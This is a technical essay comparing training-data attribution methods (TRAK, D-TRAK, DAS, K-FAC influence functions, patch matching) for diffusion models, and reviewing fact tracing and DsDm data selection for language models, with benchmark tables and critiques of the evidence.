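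DAS beat D-TRAK on every dataset in their tests. On generated images at 100 timesteps, DAS had an LDS of 30.68% against D-TRAK's 25.67% on CIFAR-2, 23.69% against 16.11% on CIFAR-10, and 32.31% against 26.53% on ArtBench-2. In the removal test on CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance was 10.58 for DAS, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK.

The LDS gains are odd evidence for the argument, though, and the removal test is better support. The output in this LDS is the denoising loss, so if the loss is the wrong target, predicting it better shouldn't count for much. Lin and colleagues answer that differences in loss and differences in predicted noise rank the retrained models in the same order. But their proof treats the retrained model as the best possible denoiser, in which case the original model could not have a lower loss than the retrained one. The claim also fits poorly with their own experiment,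 where the two differences had quite different correlations with the change in the image.

Zheng and colleagues' explanation of D-TRAK has a similar weakness. They attribute its success to the squared norm leaving out the true noise, so that a change in the norm compares the two models more directly. But D-TRAK's scores don't predict changes in the squared norm. With that norm as the output in the LDS, D-TRAK scored 0.57% on CIFAR-2 validation images, against 30.81% when the output was the denoising loss. They suspect that no additive score can predict the squared norm, because it is too far from linear in which images were in the training set. So D-TRAK's success apparently doesn't come from computing its features from the right output function.

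Lin and colleagues follow the earlier practice on damping. They found that DAS also needed a λ well above the usual near-zero values, and they plot how the LDS varies with λ.

### Whether the inverse matrix is at fault

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen et al., 2025) keeps the denoising loss as the target and changes the matrix. Influence functions, the older statistical method that TRAK approximates, estimate the effect of removing a training example by multiplying the query's gradient, the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) and the training example's gradient. The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so every practical method uses a substitute.

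The usual substitute comes from writing the loss as a convex outer function of an inner function, and treating only the inner function as linear in the parameters. The result depends on where one makes the split:

- If the inner function is the network's output and the outer function is the squared error, the matrix is the average of 2JᵀJ.
- If the inner function is exp(−loss) and the outer function is −log, the matrix is the average of the outer products of the loss gradients, called the empirical Fisher. TRAK's ΦᵀΦ is a projected version of this.

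The second matrix equals the Hessian only if exp(−loss) is linear in the parameters. The first requires only that the network's output be linear in them, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues choose the first. They invert it with K-FAC, which approximates each layer's block by a product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. With K-FAC, they don't need random projection. The gradients on either side of the matrix are the ones that appear in the derivation.

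They describe D-TRAK as replacing the true noise in the loss with zero. This changes both the gradients and the matrix in TRAK, but it would not change the matrix in their own method, since 2JᵀJ doesn't contain the true noise.

This suggests a possible explanation for D-TRAK. TRAK's matrix consists of terms Jᵀ(ε_θ − ε)(ε_θ − ε)ᵀJ, and D-TRAK's has ε_θ in place of the error ε_θ − ε. When ε_θ is close to the true noise, its entries are roughly independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of Jᵀε_θε_θᵀJ should be roughly JᵀJ, provided J doesn't vary much with the noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate JᵀJ similarly, by multiplying J by random vectors drawn for the purpose. D-TRAK may therefore have a better matrix by accident, even though it uses the wrong gradients on either side of it. DAS also keeps the error out of its matrix.

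The table gives the LDS, in per cent, for predicting the loss on generated images. The first number in each cell was obtained with the best damping value and the second with a default from earlier work.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC influence | 26.7 / 26.2 | 22.6 / 20.4 | 16.9 / 16.0 |
| D-TRAK | 20.9 / 0.1 | 15.4 / 0.9 | 13.8 / 1.0 |
| TRAK | 10.3 / 1.3 | 8.9 / 5.2 | 9.8 / 7.5 |

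With tuned damping, K-FAC influence clearly outperforms D-TRAK. With default damping, D-TRAK is useless, while K-FAC influence loses at most about two points. The default-damping result matters most for someone without a benchmark to tune on. K-FAC influence's performance also supports the explanation in terms of the matrix, because the theoretically correct gradients work well with a better matrix. This evidence isn't conclusive, because K-FAC influence also differs from TRAK in not using random projection.

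The removal test separates the methods less clearly. Deleting 10% of CIFAR-2 raised the loss on the generated images by 0.0044 (standard error 0.0006) with K-FAC influence and by 0.0037 (standard error 0.0005) with D-TRAK. On CIFAR-10 the two methods were about equal.

Even with a better matrix, the wrong function can still work better. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tried to predict changes in the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability of generating an image, which weights the timesteps differently from the training loss. On CIFAR-2, K-FAC influence reached 13.6% when it used the gradient of the ELBO for the query, below D-TRAK's 18.5%, but 27.1% when it used the gradient of the training loss. They traced part of this to the timesteps. The loss at a noisier step was often a good substitute for the loss at a less noisy one, and sometimes gave better predictions than the matching loss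 did, for reasons that remain unexplained.

They also made two observations that bear on the choice of target. First, influence functions predicted far too often that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated image, when removal mostly raised it. DAS scores are squares and can't be negative, which might account for some of their advantage, but they also can't identify images that raise the loss on the query. Second, with a large enough training set, the probability of generating a given image was almost the same whichever half of the data the model was trained on, so for models trained on very large datasets there may be little change in probability to attribute.

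We can't rank DAS against K-FAC influence from these numbers. D-TRAK scored 25.67% on generated CIFAR-2 images in one set of experiments and 20.9% in the other, so the setup evidently affects scores as much as the choice of method does.

### Attribution without the model, with weights, and by distillation

A later method, presented in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025), uses no gradients. It builds on the exact formula for the ideal denoiser of a finite dataset. This denoiser averages the training images, giving more weight to those closer to the noisy input. A denoiser that sees only a small neighbourhood of each pixel does the same with patches. The method uses these weights as attribution scores. It compares each patch of the noisy query with the patches of every training image, adds up the weights of the 100 best matches per image, and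 repeats this at five noise levels and two resolutions. It needs the training images and the generated picture but no access to the model.

They used the same test images and retraining protocol as Zheng and colleagues, so the scores are comparable. The table gives the LDS on generated images, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch comparison | 15.91 | 7.41 | 13.92 |
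| TRAK, 100 timesteps | 15.87 | 10.33 | 14.71 |
| D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | 18.82 | 11.05 | 16.84 |
| D-TRAK, 100 timesteps | 25.67 | 16.11 | 21.47 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method comes close to the 10-timestep version of D-TRAK, but the gap to the 100-timestep version is much wider. Their removal test gave mixed results. On CIFAR-2, deleting the 1,000 images chosen by patch comparison gave a larger median pixel distance than deleting those chosen by D-TRAK (8.43 against 7.68), but a slightly higher CLIP similarity (0.92 against 0.91).

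More surprisingly, patch comparison, which doesn't use the model at all, predicts the model's loss on CIFAR-2 as well as plain TRAK does with 100 gradients per image. The patch sizes were chosen by their LDS on validation images, which helps a little, but the result still suggests that much of what these scores capture on small datasets is how the images relate to each other rather than anything particular to one trained network. D-TRAK's lead over patch comparison is therefore a better measure of what the gradients add.

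Li and colleagues, whose learned weights also helped to separate subjects from styles, build on methods such as D-TRAK. They divided the LoRA parameters of a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on ArtBench-2 into 128 groups and computed D-TRAK scores from each group alone. The LDS varied widely between groups. Two of the blocks that increase the image's resolution had the highest average, 5.58%, while groups in the shallower blocks contributed very little. An unweighted sum over all parameters therefore mixes useful gradients with nearly useless ones.

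Li and colleagues apply the weights to the query gradient and learn them without labels. Their method assumes that the training images with the highest current scores are the influential ones, and adjusts the weights to raise the average score of those images relative to the overall size of the scores. It then repeats this with the new ranking. They report more accurate attribution for images and text. The procedure risks reinforcing mistakes in the original ranking, so its accuracy must depend on the method it starts from.

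*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà et al., 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its target is the change in the model's score, the direction in which the model moves a noisy image during generation. For these diffusion models, this is the same as the change in predicted noise that DAS uses, but it also covers flow matching, a related way of training image generators. The method sums the output values into one number and takes its gradient, which is D-TRAK's average variant up to a constant factor. The matrix comes from K-FAC. The method also adds the same noise to the query and training images, so that their gradients differ only because of the images themselves.

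In their ablations, leaving out the prediction error and the leverage barely changed the ranking. This agrees with D-TRAK, which has no such factor, but differs from the result for classifiers, where removing Q lowered the LDS by about a fifth.

Computing these scores still takes a backward pass for each image, so Liu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the ranking from the diffusion model's internal activations. The network represents each image with as few as 768 numbers, and a nearest-neighbour search then finds the attributed images. The search takes milliseconds, less than generating the picture, and cuts the time per query by four to five orders of magnitude while keeping most of the accuracy. This makes it possible to attribute every picture a service generates, which none of the gradient methods can do quickly. In removal tests on three datasets, the full gradient method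 beat the best unlearning-based method, which fine-tunes the model separately for each query, on two of them. That result doesn't show how the full gradient method compares with D-TRAK.

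## Language models: tracing facts and selecting training data

Since each token that a language model predicts is a classification over its vocabulary, Park and colleagues add up TRAK's output function for classifiers over the predicted tokens:

f(z; θ) = Σⱼ log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ))

Here pⱼ is the probability of the correct token at position j. They applied this to mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model that they fine-tuned to fill in masked names. For example, given "__ is the capital of France", the model has to produce "Paris". The sum includes only the tokens of the masked name.

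If the name is a single token, the derivation for classifiers applies unchanged. With several tokens it becomes approximate, for much the same reason as with CLIP. The gradient of the training loss weights each token's gradient by that token's 1 − pⱼ, but Q contains only one weight per text. Suppose a name has two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.10. The loss gradient weights them by 0.01 and 0.90, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. A single weight based on the average probability would be 0.455 for both. The error could be large in a long text if the model already predicts most of the tokens well.

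### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

Fact tracing means finding the training texts that led a model to state a given fact. Akyürek and colleagues built the FTRACE-TREX benchmark from encyclopedia abstracts. It has about 1.56 million training examples, each labelled with the facts it states. Researchers fine-tune a model on these examples and keep the queries it answers wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. For each of these queries, an attribution method ranks a set containing all the training texts that state the fact and 300 others.

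The benchmark uses mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first correct text, averaged over queries. If the first correct text is at rank 1 for one query and rank 4 for another, the score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 0.77.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the texts had mattered for training. They chose 50 facts and deleted the 500 texts that TRAK ranked highest for each, about 18,000 in total. In a second condition they deleted BM25's top 500 for each fact, a similar number in total, and in a third they deleted all 10,780 texts labelled as stating one of the facts. They fine-tuned new models on what remained and averaged the results over eight models. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34% without TRAK's texts, by 10% without BM25's, and by 12% without the texts that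 state the facts.

Park and colleagues conclude that finding text that supports an answer is a different task from finding the text that caused it. A search engine can do the first without access to the model, but the second depends on how the model learned. They suggest three reasons why the two might differ:

- The labels may be wrong or incomplete, although they doubt that this explains such a large gap.
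- The model may combine facts. It could learn from separate texts that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, and neither text would count as stating which country has the largest pyramid.
- The model may learn a pattern. A text calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help it to call a person from Korea "Korean".

### The removal test repeated, with and without Q

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues repeated the removal test and found a problem with the original baseline. Park and colleagues measured each drop from 100%, because they had chosen facts that the fine-tuned model answered correctly. But when Yu and colleagues retrained on all the data with new random seeds, the models answered only about 86% of such facts correctly. If the same was true in the original experiment, retraining alone could account for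 the drops of 10% and 12%, and for part of TRAK's 34%.

Yu and colleagues measured drops from these retrained models instead, and deleted the same number of texts for every method. They also computed TRAK from one model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten. The table gives the results of deleting 11,522 texts. EK-FAC refines the K-FAC approximation used for diffusion models. In its second row, the gradient of the log-odds replaces the loss gradient of each training text.

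| Texts deleted | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of fact-stating texts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK without Q | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 27% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All fact-stating texts | 9 | 100% |

There is good evidence for the distinction between supporting an answer and causing it. Deleting every text that states the facts lowers performance by only nine points, while several methods find texts whose deletion lowers it much more. TRAK as published is no longer among these methods, at least with a single model. It is among them when Q is left out, although the two versions were close with only 2,000 deletions, at 9 and 13 points.

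In the rerun, deleting the texts chosen by TRAK without Q lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on other facts of the same kind, but no method's deletions changed accuracy on unrelated facts by more than four points. Some of the deleted texts evidently taught the model how to answer a type of question. They are causes of the answer, but someone looking for the source of one particular claim would probably not want them.

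### Why Q can mislead

For classifiers, leaving out Q lowered the LDS by about a fifth, so its effect on text is surprising. A second experiment by Yu and colleagues helps to explain it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts that could not have been in its pretraining data. In one task, each of 50 made-up functions always returns the same made-up token, and N differently worded texts describe each function. In a harder task, the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues by one of their properties.

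The score is Recall@N, the share of the N texts stating a fact that rank in the top N. If ten texts state a fact and six of them are in the top ten, the score is 0.6. The table gives averages over values of N up to 50. In a third condition, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every text about a function. Each distractor is a single line in the query's exact format, with the same answer but a different function name.

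| Method | Functions | With distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The same without Q | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| The same without Q | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Leaving out Q makes much difference only when there are distractors. The model had nearly memorised the texts about the functions, so their residual weights were below 0.01, while the distractors' weights were 0.17 to 0.20. With Q, a distractor therefore ranked first for every query. Each distractor contains a random number that the model can't predict, so the distractor's high weight probably has little to do with what the model learns from it.

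The Newton formula behind TRAK suggests why Q fails on memorised texts. The full formula inverts ΦᵀRΦ, and the entries of R, p(1 − p), are also small for texts that the model fits well. Inverting the matrix raises the scores of these texts, which offsets the small factor 1 − p from Q. For a text with p = 0.99 whose gradient is perpendicular to all the others, and leaving leverage aside, the two factors give 0.01/(0.99 × 0.01), or about 1. TRAK drops R but keeps Q, which gives 0.01, while dropping both gives 1. So for memorised texts, TRAK without Q may be closer to the original formula than TRAK is, although, like D-TRAK, it seems to depart further from the derivation. This argument doesn't explain why restoring R lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2.

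On the plain function task, the size of the projection mattered far more than Q, but the number of texts per fact mattered too. With 4,000 dimensions, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 when one text described each function to 0.07 when 50 did. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, since a score for the whole text mixes the few tokens that carry the fact with many irrelevant ones. When they used log-odds gradients and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each text, EK-FAC rose from 0.59 to 1.00 on the functions, from 0.06 to 1.00 with distractors, and from 0.19 to 0.55 on the sorting rules. Standard TRAK can't average only the top tokens because its projection mixes all the tokens together.

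But part of the decline with N may not be an error. If 50 texts teach the same fact, removing any one of them should change little, so each should get a low score. Recall@N measures whether a method finds the texts that state a fact, and on FTRACE-TREX those were mostly not the texts that mattered. A distractor that ends in the right answer might also influence the model. The removal test is therefore the better reason to prefer TRAK without Q.

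### Keyword search without the keywords

BM25 does so well on the invented facts because the query and the right texts share rare words, such as the name of the function. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the training data taught a consistent false fact and matching words no longer identified the right texts. They measured the share of supporting texts among the 50 highest-ranked.

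On Llama-3.2-1B, BM25 found 24% of the supporting texts, while the five gradient methods found between 47% and 58%. On Pythia-1B, BM25 found 31% and the gradient methods found 47% to 50%. The methods differed less in mean reciprocal rank on Pythia-1B, where BM25 scored 0.771 and three of the gradient methods scored slightly lower. So BM25 still usually ranked one supporting text near the top, but it missed more of the others.

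For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the plain inner product of gradients found only 23% of the texts, while BM25 found 31%. Scaling the gradients to equal length raised the first figure to 63%, but comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which needs no gradients, did just as well. Jiao and colleagues did not test TRAK, but their results show that BM25's lead on FTRACE-TREX partly reflects how that benchmark was built, and that gradients aren't always necessary to beat BM25.

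### Choosing what to train on

Attribution scores can also help decide which texts to train on. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) use TRAK for this in a method called DsDm (dataset selection with datamodels). Given a pool of candidate texts and some target tasks, they look for the k texts that minimise the trained model's expected loss on those tasks. Finding these exactly would mean training a model on every possible subset of size k.

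DsDm replaces the true loss with the prediction of a linear datamodel, which is a sum of one weight per selected text. It averages each text's weights over the target examples and selects the k texts with the smallest averages, since these give the lowest predicted loss. If the output is instead TRAK's log-odds, which rise as the model improves, one selects the k texts with the highest average scores.

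Suppose text A scores 0.4 and 0.2 on two target questions, text B scores 0.5 and −0.3, and text C scores 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so with k = 2 DsDm keeps A and C, even though B helps most with the first question. Because the form is linear, each text's estimated effect is the same whatever else is in the set. If two texts contain the same information, DsDm can therefore select both, although the second adds little.

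The pool was C4, a large collection of web text, split into 217 million chunks of 1,024 tokens. Engstrom and colleagues computed the scores with four reference models of 125 million parameters each. They first selected data for one task at a time and trained new models of the same size. On held-out questions from the target tasks, these models matched or beat a model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Performance fell as they selected a larger share of the pool, as expected if the ranking is right. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension task, training on the lowest-ranked texts gave worse results than using random ones.

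The selected texts often don't look useful. For SQuAD, they included a garbled dictionary entry and a sofa advertisement that contained a question. Two standard methods, which choose text resembling the target task, picked cleaner passages but did not consistently beat random selection. This agrees with the FTRACE-TREX result that the texts that look most relevant need not be the ones that affect the model most.

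In the main experiment, which tested general ability, Engstrom and colleagues selected data for three targets together: SQuAD, trivia questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!, and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. They then trained larger models and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent for each group of three benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | DsDm, 1.3B | Random, 1.3B | Random, 1.8B |
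|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4 | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 60.5 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 34.3 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| All 15 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |

The 1.8-billion-parameter model used twice the training compute to reach the same average, which is the basis for the claim that DsDm doubles the value of compute. None of the other selection methods did noticeably better than random data, and giving two of them the same three targets didn't help.

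But the gain over random data comes almost entirely from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the groups most like SQuAD and Jeopardy!. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 44.9% with random data to 42.3% with DsDm, while the 1.8B model reached 50.1%. Models trained on data selected for LAMBADA alone were worse at world knowledge than models trained on random data. So DsDm is good at improving the abilities it targets, but "twice the compute" is an average over these 15 benchmarks, and a different set could give a different figure.

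### Whether the selection pays for itself

The claim also leaves out the compute used to select the data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one reference model took 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training four took 2.5 × 10²⁰, already more than the 2.0 × 10²⁰ used to train the 1.3B model.

Computing the gradients takes even more compute. The pool contains about 222 billion tokens, so one pass with a 125M model takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, and four passes take 6.7 × 10²⁰. The total is then roughly 9 × 10²⁰, not counting the projections. Matching the 1.8B model saves only 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations, so for a single 1.3B model, selection uses more than four times as much compute as it saves.

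Engstrom and colleagues reply that developers can store the gradients and reuse them whenever they train on the same pool, and that most models are much larger. Both points are reasonable. If the advantage stayed at a factor of two, selection would have saved at least as much compute as it used by the fifth 1.3B model. Training a single model of about 3 billion parameters would also save enough, because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of training tokens grows in proportion.

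But a much larger model also needs a larger pool. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 200 billion tokens, which is nearly all of C4. Selection could then leave out very little, unless the developers collected more text, and so computed more gradients, or trained on the selected texts several times. The compute needed for gradients grows only in proportion to the pool, so selection should still take less compute relative to training as models grow.

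The method also depends on texts that help a small model helping a large one. The experiments support this for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, about ten times the size of the 125M models used to choose the texts. At every size tested, the chosen texts worked better than those picked by the other selection methods. The experiments did not test whether the same texts would help a model a hundred times larger still.

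Jiao and colleagues report less encouraging results, although they tested neither TRAK nor DsDm. They took a partly trained model with one billion parameters, selected 100,000 web texts with LAMBADA as the target, and continued training for 200 steps. From the later of their two starting points, random data gave a mean accuracy of 49.8% on seven benchmarks. Gradient similarity and BM25 both gave 50.3%, but gradient similarity used eleven times the compute. The best result, 50.6%, came from a classifier that rates how educational a text is.

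Such a short training run makes it hard for any method to outperform the others. But the gradient methods did no better when the same researchers selected instruction data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On all three target tasks, gradient similarity scored below the average for random selection, while a weighted comparison of the model's internal representations matched or beat that average. Neither gradient method in that test multiplies by TRAK's inverse matrix, so a direct comparison with DsDm could still give a different result.
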